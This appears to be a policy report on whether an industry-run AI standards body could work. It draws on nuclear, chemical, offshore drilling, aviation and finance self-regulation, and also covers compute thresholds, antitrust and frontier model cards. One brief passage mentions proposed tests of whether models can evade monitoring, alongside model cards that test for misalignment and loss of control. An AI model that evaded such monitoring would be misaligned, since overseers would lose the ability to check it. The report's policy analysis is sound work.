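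The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-policing body, needed the regulator's backing. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the response from the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters, and held more meetings. The problems continued until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut in March 1987. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting it, INPO convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the plan. INPO also criticised the management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. The Oil Spill Commission treats this as the moment when INPO earned its authority. But more than two years of private pressure had failed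 to fix the plant, and INPO's criticism forced the executives out only after the regulator had closed it.

In the standard history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes a surprising success and credits what he calls communitarian regulation, in which companies hold one another to a shared idea of good conduct. The title refers to the utilities' discovery that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Later figures fit his account. By 2010, the industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the Oil Spill Commission reports a sixfold fall in its rate of radiation accidents. A 1998 MIT study, described in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according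 to INPO's Jeff Place, so much of what INPO asked for paid for itself.

It is harder to establish how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined at about the same time, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its own rules in the same years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

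### Chemicals: a programme that researchers could test

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of chemical companies was already falling, and polls found that most Americans didn't distinguish between them. In 1989, the industry's US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership.

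Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but did not set targets. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but chose how much to reduce and could meet the requirement by saving paper in its offices. Each year it graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

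Because many chemical companies stayed out, economists could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic emissions reports that US plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions, and a company's score was the weighted average for its plants.

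Companies with worse scores and companies in dirtier branches of the industry were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the normal year-to-year variation in a company's score. When King and Lenox compared companies only with their own past records, the effect was no longer significant, partly because few companies had joined or left during the period. They therefore concluded with some confidence that membership hadn't helped, but were more cautious about whether it had done harm.

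A second test compared the years before and after Responsible Care began. From 1990, companies outside the programme cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than they had before, while members sped up by less than 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had stayed out. They also call it a possible smokescreen, because membership made good and bad companies look alike.

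These comparisons can mislead, because if the companies that join are the ones that find it hard to cut pollution, members will look worse even when the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method. If Dow Chemical comes under local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the whole company becomes more likely to join Responsible Care, but the pressure doesn't directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. Economists can therefore use such pressures to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. This assumes that Dow doesn't apply in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, which is debatable.

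With that correction, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals about four years of progress.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method matched members with similar non-members and found a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

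One explanation for the difference is that an accident damages the company's own plant and stops production, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If that is right, a voluntary programme can help companies do what is already in their interest, but it will do much less to reduce harm to outsiders.

The association later added the outside checks that its critics had asked for. From 2005, independent auditors had to certify each member every three years. The auditors visited headquarters and plants to see whether the company had a system for setting and meeting environmental goals (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The certificate did not require any particular level of emissions.

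Third-party certification made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Outside auditors evidently achieve little by confirming that a company has a management system. An audit of whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework has the same limitation unless someone also tests the models and judges whether the framework is good enough.

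### Offshore drilling: what the commission wanted and what the industry built

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and causing one of the largest marine oil spills in history. The Oil Spill Commission blamed decisions by three companies and found that federal rules had gaps in some critical areas. For example, no meaningful regulation covered how to cement a well or test the cement.

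The regulator had long adopted standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), which was also the industry's main lobbyist. API had spent years opposing a rule that would have required every operator to have a safety management system. One industry representative told the commission that API's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could reach. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both.

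The commission recommended a safety institute modeled on INPO and insisted that it be separate from API. In March 2011, API created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (2023), a study of API's response to the spill, describes how the Center works.

| | The commission's institute | The Center for Offshore Safety |
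| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Separate from API | API approves its board members, charter and annual plans |
| Membership | The government could make joining a condition of drilling | Voluntary for companies outside API; 18 members in March 2021, in an industry with about 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors |
| Inspections | Its own staff, with experts on loan from companies | It accredits outside firms, which audit the operators |
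| Standards | The best in the world, from any source | Its own audit standards, alongside federal rules based on an API document |
| Results | Companies report their scores to their boards and insurers | Audit reports go to the regulator; members share safety data in confidence |

The Center has had some success accrediting auditors, one of the jobs SAFA would do in AI. After the spill, the government made safety management systems compulsory and required audits of them. In the first round, auditors used such different methods and formats that the regulator couldn't tell whether many of the systems worked. The Center then wrote common audit standards and began accrediting audit firms, and the regulator made both compulsory. The next rounds produced more consistent reports that the regulator could compare.

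But the auditors mostly worked through a checklist of 17 elements and did not concentrate on the most dangerous operations. Most deficiencies in the second and third rounds were in the same few areas, including safe work practices and the condition of equipment. The regulator published almost nothing about the results until 2020, and it seems to have mainly penalized companies that missed paperwork deadlines. It may also have lost the chance to build its own expertise, because others did the audits.

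In their 2016 report *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine repeated the call for an independent body. They suggested separating the Center from API and wanted membership to be compulsory. The Center's director, Charlie Williams, replied in Oil & Gas Journal ("Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety") that he would love everyone to join but that non-members could already use the Center's tools. The Center had 20 members in 2016 and 18 in 2021.

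Those members include many of the largest companies and account for more than 60% of offshore operations, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). The academies concluded that the industry had become better at managing the risk of a disaster, and attributed the improvement partly to the Center and also to new regulations and equipment for capping wells. They also found that the data were too immature to measure that risk. Some companies managed the risk well, but a voluntary body has the most trouble reaching those that managed it badly, which are the most likely to cause the next spill.

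Control by a trade association matters because an association such as API works by consensus, which gives its least ambitious members a great deal of influence. The industry helps write INPO's standards, but INPO makes the decision, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research centre.

### Aviation: the regulator's deputies inside the manufacturer

Aviation went further and gave the regulator's work to the manufacturer's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that every new aircraft design is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to approve technical data on its behalf. In early 2011, the Oil Spill Commission called this a good example of industry and government sharing experts. Major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five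 by 1991, even though the number of flights had grown at least tenfold.

By then the FAA had stopped choosing the individual deputies, who had dealt directly with its engineers. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed them itself in a unit of about 1,500 people, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the unit.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Several inquiries then examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft.

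According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first let Boeing approve 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and by late 2016 Boeing was approving 79 of 91. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, after FAA engineers first reviewed it. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set the training requirements did not. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

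The final report of the House Transportation Committee (2020) found that some of the deputies knew of problems that never reached the FAA. In one case, Boeing staff proposed in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A deputy agreed. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the deputies who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

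Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must now approve the individual deputies, and companies may not interfere with their work. Before it delegates approval of a critical system, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training.

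The case is relevant to plans to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. The deputies had plenty of access to Boeing, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. An evaluator with an employee's access to an AI developer needs a different employer and a way to report problems without going through the developer. MCAS also shows why an assessment has to be repeated when the product changes. AI developers often adjust a model or its safeguards after testing, and an evaluator who isn't told will have approved a different system from the one in use.

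### Which of INPO's conditions hold for AI

Andrew King, who carried out the first study of Responsible Care with Michael Lenox, later summarised what effective programmes have in common. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, they discipline members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and have a forum for changing the rules. An AI standards body could provide the checks and the forum itself, but discipline depends on the industry and the government around it. In this respect, AI developers only partly resemble nuclear utilities.

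Frontier AI most closely resembles nuclear power in its small number of companies. The chief executives of the frontier developers could easily meet in one room, as the chief executives of the utilities do. But INPO included every US operator of a nuclear plant. A frontier body that left out Meta, open-source developers or foreign companies would have no power over them, and its members' customers could still use their models. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place said that even INPO had had little contact with some of the new reactor companies, many of which are developing very small reactors. E&E News reports that some startups doubt they need INPO.

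The utilities also competed very little. Most sold electricity in their own territory at state-regulated prices, so a company lost nothing by lending its best engineers to another. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and much of what an inspector would need to see is a trade secret. The Oil Spill Commission expected similar problems in offshore drilling, where companies feared exposing their technology to rivals and breaking antitrust law by cooperating. INPO's practice of borrowing two-thirds of each review team from the industry would therefore be hard to copy. An AI body would need more permanent staff, paid at rates competitive with the developers'. INPO had a budget of $99 million in 2010, about ten times CAISI's today.

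An accident at one nuclear plant can harm every operator. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires each of them to contribute if the accident costs more than that plant's own insurance covers, and they all depend on the public's tolerance of nuclear power. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), a talk by a former head of INPO, lists 97 cancelled plants and billions of dollars in lost capital among the industry's troubles. AI developers have no mutual insurer and no duty to pay for one another's accidents, and a developer that causes an incident may simply lose customers to its rivals. A large enough disaster could change that. Rees's interviewees described the utilities before Three Mile Island as separate baronies, so the solidarity that INPO relies on came largely from the accident. It would be better to create a shared interest before a disaster,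 for example by requiring developers to contribute to a common insurance fund.

Reactors are also easier to grade than frontier models. They follow a small number of designs and run for decades, and emergency shutdowns and radiation doses are simple to measure. Frontier models change within months, so a visit every two years would miss several generations, and experts still disagree about how to measure some of the dangers. INPO's example is therefore more useful for judging how a company manages its staff and responds to incidents than for judging a particular model.

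INPO's secrecy is a poor fit with model cards. Utilities are more candid with INPO's inspectors because INPO keeps their grades private. The public could accept this secrecy because the NRC inspected the same plants and could close them. If an AI body kept its findings private and no regulator did its own checks, outsiders would still have only the developers' model cards to rely on.

The biggest difference is that frontier AI has no regulator like the NRC, which King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, call a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish companies that took advantage of the others. CAISI has no such power. After Anthropic's suspension in June, developers can't assume that the government won't intervene, but no published standard specifies what would lead to such an order. Each of the three bills in Congress would fill the gap.

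Until one of them passes, the greater risk is that a voluntary body will be treated as a replacement for regulation. The Oil Spill Commission cites the electricity industry, which resisted rules on coal ash and offered a voluntary action plan. The Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The White House is taking a similar risk by waiting for the AI companies to agree on standards first. SAFA could still do useful work, such as accrediting auditors and making their reports comparable, as the Center for Offshore Safety did. But a developer that ignored its findings would face only more meetings and sterner letters, as Philadelphia Electric did before the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

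## Deciding who is covered, who pays and who governs

An AI standards body with no regulator behind it would have only the authority its own rules gave it. Its founders would have to decide which models and companies it covers, who funds it and who runs it. Those decisions would probably last a long time, because any member that benefits from them will want to keep them.

### Compute thresholds and benchmark thresholds

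With a compute threshold, the developer has a rough idea before training starts of whether a model will be covered, and an auditor can check the compute figure against records of chips and running time. A benchmark threshold is closer to what people worry about, but it can't be applied until there is a model to test, and by then the company's own staff may be using the model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would help decide which safeguards it needed. Compute was a reasonable filter when the EU drafted its AI Act. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, then accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining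 consistently produced more capable models. Developers now improve models a great deal through later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. They also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that make a compute threshold look much worse. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The FRONTIER Act uses the same number, so its definition of a frontier model would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification from Anthropic, says the count includes reinforcement learning. A reply notes that the largest models, Fable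 and Mythos, may still have used more.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations on its own could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, but the lower threshold would also go out of date quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers can do with 10²⁵ operations what took 10²⁶ about 15 months earlier.

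Measuring pretraining more directly doesn't solve the problem. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan responded by comparing loss with scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

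| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before it applied to o3, the more capable model. This is weaker evidence against a compute threshold, since a full count of training compute includes reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't reflect. But it shows how much more capable a model can become when its pretraining hardly changes.

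One problem with benchmarks is that they become too easy as models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly solves this with a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so analysts can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. A standards body could use such a scale to replace an easy benchmark with a harder one while keeping the same threshold.

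Scores also depend on how much compute the model may use during the test. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the usual compute limits changes which tasks AI agents can solve and how fast the frontier seems to move. A developer that wanted to stay below a benchmark threshold could therefore test its model with little compute. The body should set the compute limit and run the qualifying test itself.

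I would have the body use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to decide which models to test, and the score to decide which of those need a full assessment.

If the compute figure wrongly included a model, its developer would then face one test instead of a 30-day review. According to IT之家, Kaplan also wants to supplement a threshold with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors working inside the companies.

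### Small developers, open weights and foreign models

Most proposals exempt small companies, for which the cost of testing and reporting could be ruinous. Anthropic's June framework, which accompanied Amodei's essay, would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It would therefore cover a laboratory that spent billions before selling anything. FRONTIER's heavier duties would not apply to that laboratory, because they cover only companies that meet both a revenue and a spending requirement.

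Any exemption based on money assumes that dangerous models are expensive to build, and distillation weakens that assumption. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, nearly equalled the best American models. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many people suspected Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. A safer rule would end a small company's exemption once one of its models passed the qualifying score.

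Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. An assessment before release therefore matters more for these models than for closed ones, and it should test them without safeguards. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that nearly every big AI company, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not, although Amodei agreed that such models widen access and strengthen competition. SAFA's reported plan to leave many open-source developers out of its first round would avoid a conflict with the supporters of open weights, but it would also exempt the models that are hardest to withdraw.

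A foreign developer has little reason to join an American body unless it wants American customers. Kahn notes that if passing the tests became a condition of distribution in the US, foreign companies would have to pass them too, and other countries might come to rely on the results, as many rely on US drug approvals. The condition would not apply to a model that a government built for its own military. It would also be hard to enforce against a downloadable model unless it covered the American cloud companies that host such models for customers.

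A standards body can't put off dealing with foreign models, either. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind the American frontier. If that is right, by the middle of 2027 they would reach a threshold set at today's frontier.

### How FINRA works and where it falls short

FINRA, the model for both Hassabis's proposal and SAFA, gets its money from the brokerage firms it regulates, which pay fees based on their revenue, number of registered brokers and trading volume. The firms also have seats on the board, but public governors, who come from outside the industry, must outnumber industry governors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, warn that this protection can weaken as the public governors' interests change.

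The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rule changes, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. A firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, writes that the White House was considering putting an AI body under the SEC as well. Congress has given other agencies similar roles, although Kahn calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority over self-regulatory organisations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, oversees the private body that writes reliability standards for the power grid. Congress could also put an AI body under the Commerce Department, where CAISI already tests frontier models.

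Critics say FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are too low and that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to comply properly. Under FINRA's published guidelines, hearing panels should set penalties high enough to deter misconduct, and FINRA can also suspend or expel a firm.

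A second complaint is that FINRA did not use its new power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", which warns investors. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. FINRA's rule gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff, so the threat may have changed some firms' behaviour. But an outsider could not tell whether firms had avoided the label that way or FINRA had been lenient. An AI body with a similar power should publish how many developers met the criteria for a sanction, how many avoided it and why.

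### Why it matters who chooses the auditor

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, had a worse conflict of interest than FINRA. Before 2008, the bank that issued a mortgage security usually paid the agency that rated it, an arrangement called issuer-pays. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could hire another. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky home loans, which then failed in huge numbers.

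The government had also protected the agencies from competition. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, writes that the SEC gave three agencies official status in 1975 without publishing criteria for others to qualify. There were still only three 25 years later.

Nguyen and colleagues call the issuer-pays model of credit rating the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The analogy fits FINRA less well, because a brokerage can't switch to a more lenient regulator and its fees don't depend on the result of an inspection. The White House accord is closer to the rating agencies, because each AI company hires its own auditor. A standards body could avoid the worst of this conflict of interest by charging every developer according to a formula and assigning the auditors itself.

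A funding formula would still leave the body dependent on each developer. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm can leave it short of money. If the five or so frontier developers shared the cost equally, any one of them could threaten to withdraw about a fifth of the budget. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that developers commit money for several years at a time, and that the same agreement cover access to their models, including unreleased ones.

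### Keeping industry money away from the standards

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose splitting the work of a standards body into three parts, each with separate finances. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI advisor at NIST.

The first part would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would take no money from AI companies. The second would build shared testing tools so that different evaluators' results are comparable. Industry would pay for this part, perhaps through MLCommons, the benchmark consortium. The third would evaluate the models. The proposal suggests that an institution that can handle classified research, such as RAND, and a civil rights group, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, jointly coordinate existing evaluators in governments, nonprofits and universities.

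They would also set rules for handling secrets before there are any. Ratings would be public, detailed findings would go to the developer in confidence, and the most dangerous details would be classified. Intelligence staff could tell evaluators about threats but would not write the tests. Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats. Because models change so quickly, the body would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model on a single date. Given the chemical industry's experience with such certificates, certification would also have to include tests of the models themselves.

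The specifications should be the cheapest part to finance. For example, 40 specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $20 million a year. That is twice CAISI's current budget, but a draft bill from June would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, so the standards would be exposed to political pressure instead of industry pressure. Foundations could help, but neutral money is scarcer than it sounds because some of the largest donors to AI safety hold stakes in AI companies.

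Evaluation is harder to fund because it needs a great deal of computing power and people whom the developers also want to hire. The article doesn't specify who would pay the evaluators. Industry money seems unavoidable, but it would do less harm here than in the specifications, provided that the developers couldn't choose their evaluators or withhold payment after a bad result.

SAFA appears to be taking the opposite approach, with the developers choosing the leaders. Candidates for its top posts reportedly include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Li also lists Paul Christiano as a possible scientific adviser. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he has the expertise such a body needs but also a tie to one of the companies it would judge. The field has so few experts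 that a ban on all such ties might leave nobody to appoint, so rules on when an adviser must step aside would be more practical.

### The cartel charge

Gomez published his article on September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies both writing them and deciding how fast the technology advances, an arrangement he calls a cartel. Two days later, he told an investment summit that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has his own interest in the matter, but others in the industry have the same worry about SAFA's threshold.

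The developers reply that competition is part of the danger. In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Altman says companies should be able to coordinate to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". The developers disagree about whether the law already lets them coordinate. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

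### What competitors may agree on

Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of agreement. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal whatever the justification. They usually judge technical standards more leniently, by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

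| Agreement between AI developers | Likely position under antitrust law |
| --- | --- |
| A common format for model cards, or shared safety tests | Usually lawful |
| Warning one another about cyberattacks and security flaws | Usually lawful; the antitrust agencies have said so about cybersecurity |
| A threshold or certificate that a rival needs in order to sell | Lawful if the criteria are fair; risky if the members use it to shut rivals out |
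| Delaying releases or limiting training together | Doubtful, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output |
| Fixing prices or dividing up customers | Illegal |

In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to attend a meeting of the association that writes the US electrical code and vote against a rival plastic product. The plastic product lost by four votes, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to protect the steel makers from antitrust liability. SAFA would be vulnerable to a similar claim if its founders set a threshold mainly to keep out a competitor.

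The other case is relevant to a joint slowdown. A society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is unsafe would make much the same argument. Some antitrust experts think existing doctrines allow coordination to prevent a catastrophe, but a company would take a considerable risk by relying on them.

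Government supervision can remove much of that antitrust risk. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix commission rates without breaking antitrust law, because the SEC had the power to review those rates. A purely private SAFA would have no such protection. A 2004 law offers a smaller benefit to standards organisations. Those that notify the antitrust agencies of their work don't have to pay triple damages if they lose a case. They are expected to be open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part.

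Competitors had little official guidance on collaborating in 2026. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had withdrawn their guidelines on the subject, which had included "safety zones" for certain arrangements (DLA Piper, 2026). In February, the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, urged them to provide more certainty about cooperation on standards and safety testing.

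Officials were wary of anything broader. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted a strong AI industry that didn't break the rules on sharing information and collaborating. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. By October, the administration was calling the exemption bid "moat-digging" (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

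SAFA's founders could still ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a specific plan. In July the department resumed its business review letters, in which it tells companies how it views conduct they are considering (Morrison Foerster, *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?*, 2026). A favourable letter would not stop a rival from suing. The founders would have a stronger case with the department and in court if they published the criteria for coverage, let companies such as Cohere and Meta help write them, and allowed any developer that failed an assessment to appeal to people who don't work for its competitors.

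## What today's model cards report and why they are hard to compare

A new standards body would start with the model cards that developers already publish. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, lists 28 from nine developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. The large American developers test for much the same dangers, but their cards are hard to compare because the companies use different tests, run them on different versions of their models, and interpret the results differently.

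### Five developers' cards

The table covers the three companies planning SAFA. It draws on Anthropic's September card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | More than 200 pages | About 28,000 words | A 14-page card and a 217-page safety report |
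| Published | The week of release | The day of release | October, after selected partners got the model on September 30 |
| Severe risks tested | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, misalignment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
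| Outside testers | METR, among others | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, among others | Independent testers for each kind of misuse |
| Safeguards during tests | On for some tests and off for others; each section states which version it covers | Outside biology testers had a version with some safeguards off | Thresholds judged on the model without safeguards; safeguards tested separately |

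Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI followed in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. Any comparison of the latest model cards is therefore out of date within weeks.

Meta's report on its model Muse Spark has the clearest structure of the five. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of eight release documents, Meta first reports the risk without safeguards, then describes the safeguards, and then judges the remaining risk. Meta found that the unprotected model probably reached its high-risk category for chemistry and biology, but considered the protected version acceptable for use in its Meta AI assistant. This structure lets readers see how much depends on the safeguards working.

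xAI, now called SpaceXAI, groups its tests differently. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has sections on the potential for abuse, "concerning propensities" and abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), outside evaluators tested an early version of the model, with a focus on catastrophic risk. Their results may not hold for the version that customers got.

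### Why length is a poor guide

Page counts can mislead as a measure of disclosure, because a developer may split its material across several documents. Counts that circulated in July 2026 gave 319 pages for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's Gemini 3, so Anthropic appeared to disclose about twelve times as much as Google. The 319 is correct, but Google had split its material on Gemini 3 Pro between a short card, a separate report on dangerous capabilities and a supplement on methods. The count for Gemini 4 Argon is 14 or 217 pages, depending on which document is used.

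Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, approves of having a short card and a long report. Samadi sees a drawback, because the short card circulates widely while the evidence stays in the long report, which few people open.

The three companies give similar amounts of space to biological risk. Anthropic's September card has 16 pages on chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card also has 16 pages on biology, which *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reviews. Google's has 12 pages, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons. Much of the extra length in Anthropic's card comes from other subjects, including 40 pages on general capabilities and 27 on model welfare (whether the model has interests of its own that matter).

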